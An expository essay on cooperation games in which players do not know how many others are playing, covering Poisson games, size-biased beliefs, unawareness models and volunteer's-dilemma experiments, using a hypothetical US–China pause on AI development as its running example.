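# Cooperation when the number of players is unknown

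## What changes when players cannot count each other?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A standard model assumes that every player knows who else is playing, but in real life players often don't. A fishing crew does not know how many other boats work the same stock at night, and a bidder in a sealed auction may not know how many rival bids there are. Economists call this population uncertainty. Hillenbrand and Winter (2018), in *Volunteering under population uncertainty*, point out that research on cooperation has, with very few exceptions, assumed that everyone knows who the players are and how many there are. They think this assumption is too restrictive and doubt that it often holds in real life.

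A hypothetical deal between the United States and China to pause AI development is simple enough to use as an example. Each country would stop building more powerful AI systems on condition that the other stopped too. No such deal exists, but the two governments agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues for slowing down but calls an outright pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

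Each government has the obvious worry that the other will carry on in secret. A less obvious worry is that another state or a company may be running a third project that neither government has noticed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next closest actor caught up, likely in a couple of years.

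The economist Li Gan has modelled a pause between the two countries leading in AI. Drawing on older work by Axelrod and Keohane, Gan (2026) writes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and that such a pause would meet both conditions. However, the claim that the players are few assumes that two is the correct count.

### Two dilemmas

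A game is any situation in which several players each make a choice and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. A strategy is a player's complete plan for what to do in every situation that may come up. A payoff is a number for how good a result is for a player, by that player's own standards. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody.

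The relevant choice is restraint, which means not taking an action that benefits the actor but harms or endangers the group. Restraint often produces a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone whether or not they contributed. If a pause in AI development lowers the risk that humans lose control of AI, it lowers that risk equally for the countries that paused and for a project that never slowed down, so each player is tempted to let the others pause.

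Each cell in the table below gives first the payoff of the government choosing the row, then the payoff of the government choosing the column.

| | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 14, 14 | 6, 18 |
| Race | 18, 6 | 10, 10 |

Each government gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 18 rather than 14 if the other holds back, and 10 rather than 6 if the other races. So both race and get 10, although both would get 14 if they held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round mutual racing is its only Nash equilibrium. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the nuclear arms race as an example. A state loses 1 by building the weapons, and a state that gets them first can take 2 from its opponent. If both build, each loses 1 and they end up in a standoff.

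In another version of the game, only the payoff for racing alone changes. It falls from 18 to 12 because whoever races ahead also runs a serious risk of losing control of what it builds.

| | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 14, 14 | 6, 12 |
| Race | 12, 6 | 10, 10 |

A government that expects the other to hold back now does better by holding back too (14 against 12). If it expects the other to race, it still does better by racing (10 against 6). So mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

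The dispute over which table fits AI is largely about that one number, the payoff from winning alone. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the dangers of artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) make a race to build it a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the more guarded claim that racing is not always a state's best strategy and that a moratorium serves its self-interest under certain conditions. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

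If the second table is the right one, a government's best choice depends on the probability p that it assigns to the other government holding back. Holding back is worth 14p + 6(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 12p + 10(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 2/3, so a government should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. The threshold is sensitive to the payoffs, and would rise to four-fifths if racing alone were worth 13 instead of 12. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, states the same condition without the algebra, writing that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

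### Three kinds of ignorance

A government may lack that confidence for quite different reasons, and discussions of AI agreements often run them together.

An agreement may face a hidden player, an actor whose existence or participation the others have not detected. This player may not have signed the agreement. It has declared no sites for inspectors to visit, and the others cannot threaten it with penalties because they don't know who it is. A wide search helps, as do efforts to bring more countries in. Scher and colleagues propose tracking AI chips from the few factories that make them, and looking for existing chips through intelligence work, power consumption and whistleblowers. They would offer reluctant states access to AI infrastructure for joining, and impose sanctions if that fails.

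A hidden defector is a party to an agreement that breaks it in secret. The other parties know its name, have its signature, and probably know where many of its data centres are. The remedy is inspection backed by punishment. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable and its consequences severe enough to make compliance the better choice. Gan derives a similar condition in a model of two countries, which can support a pause when the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either of them gains from cooperating. The model has no third country, though, and even perfect inspections between Washington and Beijing would reveal nothing about a data centre somewhere else.

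The remaining case is a known rival of unknown strength. This rival may be keeping every promise, but the others do not know how far along it is or how fast it could move if it chose to. In Gan's illustrative example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. With the same lag but as much computing power as the leader, the follower needs only 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A government that misjudges its rival's computing power will therefore misjudge how closely it has to watch. The parties need measurements, such as declared computing capacity and tests of each other's systems, or failing that a wide margin of safety. Searching for new players and imposing heavier penalties do not help with this problem.

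The line between these cases is not always clear. If a company in a country that has signed the agreement hides a project from its own government, the company is a hidden player, even though the law binds it. If the government knows about the project and keeps quiet, the government is a hidden defector. The two situations may look identical from abroad, but the first calls for helping the government search and the second for confronting it.

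### Cooperation when everyone can count

When the number of players is known, everybody should defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, whatever the group size. Repeating the game can support cooperation, because a player who defects today can lose the cooperation of others tomorrow. The simplest strategy of this sort is the grim trigger, which is to cooperate at first and defect forever once anyone has defected. If players care enough about the future, everyone playing grim trigger is an equilibrium, but so is everyone always defecting.

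Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, tested how group size affects the choice between the two. They ran sessions of 24 participants, with one exception, in a laboratory in Düsseldorf. In each of a session's 21 rounds, they reshuffled the participants into groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Rounds ended at random, after 60 seconds on average, and players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. One of the three payoff schemes was the first table above. The other two made cooperation harder by either cutting the lone cooperator's payoff from 6 to 2 or raising the lone defector's from 18 to 22.

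Adding players to a dilemma often makes defection more profitable, and then nobody can tell whether people defect because the group is larger or because they gain more by defecting. In this study, a player's payoff depended on the share of the others who cooperated, so a lone defector under the first scheme earned 18 in both a pair and a group of nine. The weight that players must put on the future for grim trigger to be an equilibrium therefore stayed the same at every group size.

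Cooperation still fell steadily as groups grew, from an average of 57.2% of the time in pairs to 13.2% in groups of nine. Groups of two or three learned to cooperate as the session went on. Larger groups did not, and full cooperation among them was rare from the start.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about which strategy the others will pick when more than one could be stable. Suppose a player believes that each of the others will play grim trigger with probability p and will otherwise always defect. In a group of N, lasting cooperation requires all N − 1 others to start out cooperating, and the chance of that is p multiplied by itself N − 1 times. For the payoffs in the first table, cooperating is worthwhile only if

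p ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ)^(1/(N − 1)),

where δ is the chance that the game continues for another instant. In the experiment δ was about 0.9983 per tenth of a second. A player in a pair then needs to give the other player only a 0.2% chance of cooperating. The figure rises to 12% for each of the others in a group of four, and to 45% in a group of nine.

The formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not the level of cooperation. Even the 45% threshold is below one half, so a player who gave each of the others a 50% chance of cooperating should have cooperated at every group size. Most players in large groups did not. The case for strategic uncertainty therefore rests partly on elimination. The design rules out a change in the equilibrium condition, which leaves doubt about the others as the natural explanation. A parallel experiment by Boczoń, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2024), with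 groups of two, four and ten, gives this explanation some support. They found a similar effect of strategic uncertainty, which players were able to overcome when they could talk to each other.

When the lone defector's payoff was 22, the effect of group size was not statistically distinguishable from zero, perhaps because so strong a temptation leaves less cooperation to lose. The evidence from the two-choice version is also limited to three sessions. In three further sessions, players could cooperate by degrees, using a slider, and they cooperated far less than players who had to choose all or nothing. This gives some reason to doubt that rivals will build up restraint in small steps, though students using a slider are very different from governments.

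### What an unknown number alters

Everyone in the Düsseldorf laboratory knew the size of their group. A player who doesn't know the size has to guess it, and the guess affects what the player expects the others to do. In the trust dilemma, a government needs to be two-thirds sure that nobody else is racing. Suppose it thinks each other player will hold back with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, and that a single racer does as much damage as the rival in the table. With two others, the chance that all hold back is 0.81, and the government should hold back. With six others it is 0.53, and the government should race. If the government gives even odds to two and to six, the average is 0.67, just above the threshold, so a slight change in its guess about the number can change what it should do. The example depends heavily on independence, because the number of other players matters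 much less if they tend to hold back or race together. Game theorists have tidier ways to describe such guesses, including the Poisson game, where the number of players follows a Poisson distribution whose mean everyone knows.

Uncertainty about the number of players also affects their ability to notice and respond to a defection. Participants in the experiment could always see what share of their group was cooperating, so they could see a defection immediately. The threat behind grim trigger depends on defections being visible. But a hidden player is missing from everyone's figures. Two governments could each confirm that the other had stopped while a third project continued unnoticed.

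Detecting a defection may not be enough either. In groups larger than two, participants could see how many players had defected but not which ones, so they could punish defectors only by defecting against everybody. Governments that found traces of a secret project but couldn't tell whose it was would face much the same problem. The most obvious response would be to resume racing, which would punish a partner that may have fully kept the agreement.

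## How do game theorists model an unknown number of players?

Game theorists' standard model for players who lack information is the Bayesian game, but it works badly when players don't know who else is playing. A Bayesian game has a fixed list of players and a set of possible states of the world. Each state specifies everything a player might be unsure about, such as a rival's goals or strength. All players start with the same probabilities for these states, called the common prior. Each player then learns something, rules out the states that conflict with it and updates the probabilities of the rest. The model easily handles a government that doesn't know how much computing power its rival has, because both governments are players in every state.

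Milchtaich's *Random-Player Games* shows that the standard model can give players the wrong beliefs when participation is unknown. Suppose a game has either one player or a million identical players, with equal probability, and no player has any private information. In the standard model, each player holds the same belief in every state, so that belief must equal the prior, which gives a 50% chance that nobody else is there. But a player who is in the game should put the odds of having company at a million to one. The model goes wrong because it assigns every player a belief in every state, including states in which that player doesn't exist.

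### A list of everyone who might play

The simplest way to model an unknown number of players is to list everyone who might play and let chance determine which of them do. In the example, the list has a million names, and either one person chosen at random or everyone on the list plays. Each candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of playing in the first case and is certain to play in the second, so learning that they are playing correctly multiplies their odds of being in the second case by a million.

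Game theorists can model an unknown number of players by assuming that everyone knows how many potential players there are, but not how many will take part. Bernhard and Deschamps (2016), in *Dynamic equilibrium in games with randomly arriving players*, give as an example the auction model of Levin and Ozdenoren (2004), in *Auctions with uncertain numbers of bidders*. A theorist can write such a model as an ordinary Bayesian game by giving each potential player an extra "dummy" type, which represents being absent and whose actions affect nobody.

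A model with a known pool of potential players suits cases where people can name the candidates. Suppose each of ten countries independently has a 0.3 probability of running a secret project. An outsider expects three projects, while a country that has one expects 2.7 others, which is nine times 0.3.

The main drawback is that any player missing from the list has a probability of zero. A government that lists ten countries and forgets about companies will keep its estimate for companies at zero, whatever evidence comes in.

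Milchtaich proves that when the number of players has no upper bound, the candidates on a list cannot all hold the same beliefs about how many others are playing, even if they are alike in every other way. Shared beliefs would require each candidate's chance of playing to rise in proportion to the number of players. A candidate who plays 10% of the time when there are five players would have to play 20% of the time when there are ten, always when there are 50, and more than 100% of the time when there are 51, which is impossible. This limit hardly matters for governments, since a sensible list of countries and companies is finite, but it affects theorists because some of the most convenient probability distributions have no upper bound.

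Milchtaich's own solution identifies players by type instead of by name. In a random-player game, chance draws a finite collection of players from a space of types. A type is a description, such as "small company with a few thousand chips", and several players may fit the same one. Players know their own type and use it to work out how likely each number and mix of other players is. Payoffs are defined for any number of other players. In equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff by switching strategy, given their beliefs about the other players.

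Ordinary games, Bayesian games and auctions with an unknown number of bidders are all special cases of this framework. It is so general that it predicts little until the modeler specifies how chance draws the players. Players of different types may also hold different beliefs about how many others there are. They all hold the same beliefs only if chance first determines the number of players and then draws each player's type independently from the same distribution.

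*Maximum Likelihood Equilibria of Games with Population Uncertainty* (Voorneveld, 2000) proposes another way to choose strategies in such games, which is to pick those most likely to form a Nash equilibrium in whichever game chance selects. This seems a poor guide when the stakes differ across the possible games, because it considers how likely the strategies are to form an equilibrium but ignores how much players lose when they don't.

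### What a player learns from being in the game

The one-or-a-million example is an extreme case of a general rule. Suppose there are M candidates, all equally likely to play, and let P(n) be the prior probability that n of them do. If n play, a given candidate is among them with probability n/M. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each group size by this chance and then rescales, so M cancels and

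P(n given that I am in) = n · P(n) / E[n],

where E[n] is the average group size. This is the size-biased belief, which gives larger groups more weight because they have room for more players.

Suppose groups of 2 and 10 are equally likely, so the average size is 6. A drawn player gives the larger group a probability of 10 × 0.5 / 6, or 5/6. In 100 repetitions, about 50 small groups contain 100 players and about 50 large ones contain 500, so 500 of the 600 players are in a large group. A player who updates therefore expects 9 × 5/6 + 1 × 1/6, or about 7.7, other players. A player who forgot to update would expect five, the average size minus themselves.

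The gap between the two answers depends on how much the group size varies. For any distribution, a drawn player expects this many others:

average size + (variance / average size) − 1.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 16 here, so the formula gives 6 + 2.7 − 1, or 7.7 again. If the size is certain, the variance is zero and the player just subtracts one. In the pool of ten countries the variance is 2.1, and the formula gives 2.7 other players, as before. Being in the game is evidence of a larger group, but when the size varies little, that evidence raises the estimate by less than the one the player subtracts for themselves.

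All of this assumes that a player's chance of being in the game grows with the size of the group, which is not true of every player. The general rule is to weight each group size by the chance that this particular player would be in a group of that size. For a superpower that was certain to be in the game, that chance is 1 at every size, so the weights are all equal and the superpower learns nothing about the group's size from being in the game.

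Suppose that one superpower certainly takes part, and that either one or nine smaller projects join it, with equal probability, from a large pool of candidates. The superpower gives each case a probability of one half and expects five others. A small project gives the larger group a probability of 9/10 and expects 8.2 others, including the superpower. Both reason correctly from the same prior. The superpower would also move to 9/10 if it learned that a particular candidate, chosen in advance, had a project.

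The size-biased belief therefore makes sense for a player that could easily have been absent, such as a start-up that nobody had heard of a year ago. It makes much less sense for the United States or China, whose presence in any race to build advanced AI was never much in doubt.

### Poisson games

Most applied work uses a much simpler model. In a Poisson game the number of players follows a Poisson distribution, which needs only one number, its mean μ. The probability of exactly k players is

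P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. If μ is 2, there is a 13.5% chance of no players, 27.1% of one, 27.1% of two and 18.0% of three. Everyone knows μ. Each player's type comes from a second distribution that everyone also knows, independently of the other players' types. Payoffs depend on the player's own type and action and on how many others choose each action.

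A strategy gives each type a probability of taking each action. All players of a type have to follow the same one, because nobody knows anything about them that would tell them apart. In the notation of De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, a strategy σ leads to average behaviour τ(σ), the probability that a randomly chosen player takes each action. For a game where only one type has a choice to make, σ is a Nash equilibrium if

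U(σ, τ(σ)) ≥ U(σ′, τ(σ)) for every other strategy σ′,

where U is a player's expected payoff, averaged over all the possible numbers of other players. In words, somebody who expects everyone else to follow σ cannot gain by doing anything different. In a working paper, *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games* (1994), Myerson proved that such games have equilibria.

The Poisson distribution is attractive because two of its properties make these games easy to solve. *Population uncertainty and Poisson games* (Myerson, 1998) shows that no other distribution has both.

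When the number of players follows a Poisson distribution, the game has a property called environmental equivalence, which means that a player's belief about the number of other players is the same as an outsider's belief about the total number. Being in the game is evidence of a larger group, but players don't count themselves among the others, and these two effects cancel. Suppose an outsider gives a total of n players a probability of P(n), with mean μ. A player with k others is in a group of k + 1, and the player's size-biased belief gives that group a probability of (k + 1) · P(k + 1) / μ. For the Poisson distribution, the factor k + 1 cancels against the factorial and one μ cancels against the mean, which leaves P(k). With a mean of 2, for example, an outsider gives a total of two players a probability of 27.1%, and a player gives two others a probability of 3 × 18.0% / 2, which is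 also 27.1%.

Only the Poisson distribution makes the two beliefs match. If they match, then P(k + 1) must equal P(k) · μ / (k + 1) for every k. The chance of no players therefore fixes the chance of one, which fixes the chance of two, and so on. The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the chance of no players and gives the Poisson formula.

The other property is independent actions. If players choose between holding back and racing, the number who hold back gives no information about the number who race. Usually the two counts are related. In a group of exactly ten, seven players holding back means that three are racing, so the counts move in opposite directions. A very uncertain total makes them move together. If the group has either 2 or 10 players, for example, seeing seven hold back means that it has 10, so there may well be racers too. With a Poisson total these two effects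 cancel, and each count also follows a Poisson distribution. A player can then calculate the chance that nobody races from the expected number of racers alone.

De Sinopoli and colleagues give an example of a trust dilemma in which people decide whether to join a website for practising a foreign language. One person in seven will always join, one in seven will never join, and the rest are undecided. Staying out is worth 0.6. Joining is worth 1 if at least one other person joins and 0 otherwise. If all the undecided join, the chance that at least one other person joins is 1 − e^(−6μ/7), where μ is the expected number of people. This is below 0.6 unless μ is at least 1.07. If none of the undecided join, the chance is 1 − e^(−μ/7), which exceeds 0.6 once μ passes 6.41. So the undecided stay out when μ is below 1.07 and join when it is above 6.41. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria,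 along with a third in which the undecided choose at random.

Large numbers help in that example because a single companion is enough. They usually make restraint harder, because a single racer can spoil it. In the trust dilemma between governments, holding back pays only if the chance that nobody else races is at least two-thirds. Suppose the number of players is Poisson with mean μ, and one in ten is a commitment type, a player who always takes the same action, in this case racing. If all the others who have a choice hold back, the chance of no other racers is e^(−μ/10), so restraint by everyone with a choice is an equilibrium as long as μ is no more than about 4.1. If everyone races, the chance is e^(−μ), and universal racing is an equilibrium once μ exceeds about 0.4. Halving the share of commitment types would raise the upper limit for restraint to about 8.1.

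These figures depend on everyone knowing μ, which is a strong assumption when players don't know how many others there are. De Sinopoli and colleagues relax it by giving each player a slightly inaccurate private estimate of μ. A player on the edge of joining must then consider how many of the others have higher estimates, and has no reason to think any ranking of the estimates more likely than another. This leaves only one equilibrium. As the errors become very small, undecided players join the website if μ is above 2 and stay out if it is lower. The cut-off rises to 4.4 if joining requires two companions instead of one.

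For the restraint game, the same method predicts that players choose universal restraint only if the mean is below about 0.8, although universal restraint is possible up to a mean of about 4.1. De Sinopoli and colleagues similarly find that suspects in a gang confess when they expect the prosecutor to be holding many of them. If all of them deny the crime, they all go free, but if anyone confesses, those who denied it go to jail. The low cut-off in the restraint game applies to players who choose separately and cannot talk, so it probably understates what governments could achieve by negotiating.

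Poisson games are simple because they make strong assumptions. The variance of the number of players always equals the mean, so a modeller who expects four players cannot separately set how uncertain that number is. The Poisson distribution approximates the number of players well when many candidates decide independently and each is unlikely to take part. If one secret project makes others more likely, for instance because its designs leak, the true number will vary more than the model allows. The model also does not include a player who is certain to take part, although a theorist can add one separately.

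Bernhard and Deschamps point out that models with a random number of players have also typically left out time, and so have no notion of a player entering. In their own model, players arrive one by one, and everyone can see how many are present at each moment. The model therefore covers uncertainty about who will arrive later, but not hidden players who have already arrived.

### Planning for the worst number

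All these models require players to agree on probabilities, and sometimes players have nothing to base them on. *Resource Selection Games with Unknown Number of Players*, by Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, drops this requirement. Each player chooses one of several resources, such as roads, and each resource becomes worse to use as more players choose it. The players know only the maximum possible number of players. In a safety-level equilibrium, each player picks the strategy with the best worst case, given the strategies of the others. Since extra users always make a resource worse, the worst case is that every possible player takes part, and each player acts as if this will happen.

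This shared pessimism can leave everyone better off. Suppose three drivers choose between two roads. Road A delays a driver by 1 unit plus 1 for every other driver on it, and road B by 2 units plus 1 for every other driver on it. If the drivers know there are three of them, each takes road A with probability 0.75 and has an expected delay of 2.5. If they know only that there are at most five, each takes it with probability 0.625, as five drivers would, and the expected delay for the three falls to 2.44. Road A is normally too crowded because drivers who choose it ignore the delay they cause to others, and the fear of heavier traffic spreads them out. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that this kind of ignorance never hurts players if delay rises linearly with the number of users and there are enough players for every resource to be in use.

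This result does not carry over to restraint. In the earlier trust dilemma example, a government facing six others should race. A government that knows only that it faces at most six others will plan for six and race too, even if there is just one other and it would have done better to hold back. Pessimism about numbers eases congestion because it pushes drivers towards the emptier road, but here it pushes governments towards racing, which harms the group.

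This approach also throws information away. It gives a one-in-a-million chance of six rivals as much weight as a near certainty, and someone still has to choose the upper limit. Levin and Ozdenoren use a less drastic model, in which bidders judge each bid by its lowest expected payoff across several probability distributions. These bidders prefer to know the number of rivals when the winner pays their own bid. They are indifferent when the winner pays the second-highest bid, because it is then best to bid what the object is worth to them, however many rivals they have.

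### Players nobody has thought of

Being unaware of a third project is different from being uncertain about it. A government that gives a third project a 5% chance can update that probability, but a government that has never thought of one has no probability to update. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) models unawareness, mostly for cases in which players overlook a possible move.

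In one example, player A can stop, which gives both players 1, or pass the turn to player B. B then has two moves. The first gives A nothing and B 2, and the second gives A 2 and B 3. If A has never thought of B's second move, A stops, and both get less than they could have. If A knows about the move but thinks there is a probability p that B does not, A's expected payoff from passing is at most 2(1 − p), so passing can be better than stopping only if p is below one half.

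Halpern and Rêgo describe such situations using several games at once. One is the real game, as an all-knowing observer would see it, and the others are versions that some player might mistake for it. Each player has a separate strategy for every version they might believe they are playing. The strategies form a generalized Nash equilibrium if each is the best choice in its version, and Halpern and Rêgo prove that such an equilibrium always exists. They treat a player who makes a discovery almost as a new player, because nobody can plan for something they have never imagined.

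A player's version of the game can also leave out other players. Two governments that have never imagined a third project could both hold back, each choosing correctly in the game as it sees it, while the third project races. *Games with Incomplete Awareness* (Feinberg 2005) deals with unawareness of other players more directly. It requires a "default action" for each overlooked player so that the payoffs are well defined. Halpern and Rêgo object that it is unclear what the default should be, or why two players who have overlooked the same person should assume the same one.

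Real governments are more likely to suspect that they are missing something without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with "virtual" moves, which stand for whatever an opponent might do that the player cannot describe. The player roughly estimates the payoffs that would follow, much as a chess program scores a position without searching further. They mention that virtual players could be added in the same way, but omit them to keep the presentation simple.

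Players who have missed another player can't use an unawareness model to forecast, because writing down the full model requires knowing about the missing player. These models are therefore of little use to a government wondering whether a hidden player exists. They may be quite useful to the hidden player, which knows the real game and can work out how the others will behave while believing the game has fewer players.

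## Does not knowing the group's size make people contribute more or less?

Uncertainty about a group's size can raise or lower contributions. The direction depends on how much one player's contribution matters in small groups compared with large ones, and on whether players take their own presence as evidence that the group is large. Both effects appear in the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if at least one player volunteers, but each player would prefer that someone else did.

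### Solving the volunteer's dilemma

Let b be the benefit that everyone gets if somebody volunteers, and c the smaller cost that each volunteer pays. A volunteer gets b − c for certain. A player who abstains gets b, unless all the others abstain too. If there are k others and each abstains with probability q, the chance that they all do is q^k. When k is uncertain, the player averages this chance over the possible values of k, which gives E[q^k]. The player is indifferent between volunteering and abstaining when

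E[q^k] = c/b.

In an equilibrium where everyone behaves alike and sometimes abstains, this equation fixes q.

Suppose the cost is a quarter of the benefit, so c/b = 0.25. With two others for certain, q² = 0.25, so each player volunteers half the time. Now suppose there are either one or three others, with equal probability. If everyone still volunteered half the time, the chance that nobody else did would be 0.5 with one other and 0.125 with three. The average, 0.31, exceeds 0.25, so volunteering would be strictly better than abstaining. This happens because having one fewer player raises the chance of being needed by more than having one extra lowers it. The volunteering rate therefore has to rise to about 58% to bring the average back to 0.25.

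Hillenbrand and Winter prove that, in general, when players' beliefs about group size put more weight on the extremes but keep the same average, the volunteering rate rises or stays the same.

More volunteering does not leave the players better off, however. A volunteer gets b − c whatever the group size, and players who are indifferent get the same from abstaining. In the example, the chance that nobody volunteers falls from 12.5% to 10.6%, but the extra costs of volunteering cancel the gain. A known group can do better by settling on one person to volunteer while the rest abstain, but Hillenbrand and Winter point out that this fails if the chosen person may not be there.

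### When players learn from being in the group

The calculation above fixes what a player believes, at an average of two others. Suppose instead that groups of 2 and 4 are equally common, and that chance fills them from a large pool of candidates. Players who hold size-biased beliefs, which give larger groups more weight, put the probability of a group of 4 at two-thirds. The condition becomes

q/3 + 2q³/3 = 0.25,

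and q = 0.5 solves it exactly. Volunteering is back at 50%, the rate for a group of three. The spread still encourages volunteering, but players now expect 2.33 others instead of two, and the two effects cancel. Groups actually do a little worse. Nobody volunteers in 15.6% of them, compared with 12.5% when every group has three members, because pairs fail so often.

The effects cancel only when c/b is 0.25. Let q be the rate of abstaining in a group known to have three members, so that q² = c/b. Uncertainty raises volunteering if q/3 + 2q³/3 > q², which simplifies to (1 − q)(1 − 2q) > 0. This holds only when q is below 0.5, which means c/b is below 0.25. At c/b = 0.1, uncertainty raises the volunteering rate from 68% to 74%, but at c/b = 0.5 it lowers the rate from 29% to 27%.

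In a Poisson game, whether uncertainty about group size raises or lowers volunteering can depend on whether the average number of others or the average group size is held fixed. If the number of others is Poisson with mean μ, the volunteering rate is ln(b/c)/μ. With c/b = 0.25 and an average of two others, the rate is 69%, compared with 50% when there are exactly two others. But in a Poisson game with an average group size of three, a player expects three others, so the rate is only 46%.

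### Hillenbrand and Winter's experiment

Hillenbrand and Winter tested their theory on 438 people at the University of Bonn, each of whom made a single decision. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €4 or €5. Some participants knew that they were in a group of three. Others knew only that their group was equally likely to have 2, 3 or 4 members, or, in another version, 1, 3 or 5, and they learned the actual size after deciding. Participants set their probability of volunteering by filling a virtual urn with 100 blue or green balls, and they volunteered if the computer drew a blue one.

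The computer drew one group size for a whole session and divided everybody into groups of that size. Sessions had 24 people when the possible sizes were 2, 3 and 4, and 15 people when they were 1, 3 and 5. Each participant was equally likely to be in a group of each possible size, so they should not have taken being in the experiment as evidence of a larger group. This matches the theory, which holds a player's own belief about group size fixed, with an average of three.

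The table gives the average probability of volunteering that the theory predicts and that participants chose.

| Group size | Predicted, cost €4 | Observed, cost €4 | Predicted, cost €5 | Observed, cost €5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for certain | 36% | 42% | 29% | 41% |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 39% | 52% | 31% | 53% |
| 1, 3 or 5 | 58% | 63% | 39% | 58% |

Across both costs, the contribution rate was 41% in groups of known size, 53% with the narrower spread of possible sizes, and 61% with the wider one. Both increases over groups of known size are highly significant, but the evidence for a difference between the two spreads is weak (p = 0.097).

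A different way of forming groups could have reversed the prediction. If groups of 1, 3 and 5 had been equally common and people had been more likely to land in the larger ones, the theory's predicted rate at the higher cost would fall from 39% to 23%, below the 29% for a group of exactly three. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people who are told the odds for their own group, but weaker evidence about people who must work out those odds from the fact that they are in a group.

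The results also cast doubt on whether participants reasoned as the theory assumes. The theory predicts a small effect from the narrow spread and a much larger one from the wide spread, but most of the increase came with the narrow one. The cost made no detectable difference. Only 31 of the 438 participants chose a probability within five percentage points of the prediction.

Hillenbrand and Winter looked for other explanations and found one mechanism that works against the effect. They asked participants how often, in 100 identical situations, nobody else in the group would volunteer. Participants who gave higher numbers were less willing to volunteer, even though they thought they were more likely to be needed. The volunteering rate was about 2.4 percentage points lower for each additional ten situations in a participant's estimate. This looks like conditional cooperation, a willingness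 to contribute if others do, which is odd in a game where one volunteer is enough. It weakens the effect because the equilibrium argument relies on people volunteering when they fear that nobody else will.

A change in motives seems to strengthen the effect. Participants who did not know the group size were somewhat more likely to report a sense of duty or a wish to secure the group's payment, and less likely to report wanting someone else to bear the cost. They also thought the appropriate probability of volunteering was about 60%, compared with 54% among those who knew the size. Controlling for the reported motives shrinks the estimated effect of the wider spread by about a third. But the correlations were small, and participants answered these questions after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

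Experiments with known group sizes add to the doubt about the equilibrium explanation. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game once in groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100. When volunteering cost half the benefit, 31%, 20%, 23% and 21% volunteered, although the equilibrium rate for the largest group is below 1%. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter later found that remote workers' willingness to volunteer was insensitive to the size of their team. If people barely respond to a group's size, it is hard to see why they would respond so strongly to how much that size might vary.

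Practice may bring people closer to the theory. Kopányi-Peuker cites an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Smith in which people played 20 times and did volunteer less in larger groups. People in the Bonn experiment had no chance to learn, so its result may partly reflect their first reaction to an unfamiliar situation.

### When the benefit is divided

In many public-good games, every contribution increases the total that the group shares. Suppose each unit contributed produces r units, which the n members share equally. The contributor gets r/n back, so a selfish player gains by contributing only if the expected value of r/n is greater than 1.

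If a player's belief about group size is fixed, uncertainty about the size lowers the multiplier r needed for the player to gain by contributing. When the group is certain to have three members, r has to exceed 3. When it is equally likely to have two or four members, the average of 1/n, where n is the group size, is 0.375, so r has to exceed only about 2.67.

With size-biased beliefs, this advantage disappears. The player's probability for a group of n is then n · P(n) / E[n], so multiplying by r/n cancels n and leaves an expected return of r/E[n]. The condition for contributing is

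r > E[n],

and the spread has no effect at all. In a small group the contributor gets a larger share, but a player is less likely to be in one, and the two exactly offset each other. This depends on the equal division. If each unit contributed returned the same amount to every member regardless of n, a selfish player would not care about the group's size in the first place.

The experimental evidence on public goods is less encouraging than the result from Bonn. Hillenbrand and Winter cite an experiment by Kim in which uncertainty about group size reduced contributions to a public good whose value rose in proportion to contributions. They also cite work by Au in which uncertainty reduced cooperation on a good that needed more than one contributor. Some people held back because they feared the group would be too small to succeed.

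### Taking from a common resource

Au and Ngai (2003) studied restraint in taking from a common pool, rather than paying for a public good. Each person had one chance to request a share, and nobody received anything if the requests added up to more than the pool held. According to *How Many of Us Are There?* (de Kwaadsteniet, van Dijk and colleagues, 2008), some participants knew that their group had five members, while others knew only that it had between three and seven. Groups of uncertain size were less likely to request more than the pool held.

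This was partly because people could wait. In one version, participants chose when to make their request and could see how much others had already taken. Those who did not know the group size tended to wait until they had seen what others took. Those who knew the group had five members were more likely to ask at once, and on average asked for slightly more than a fifth of the pool.

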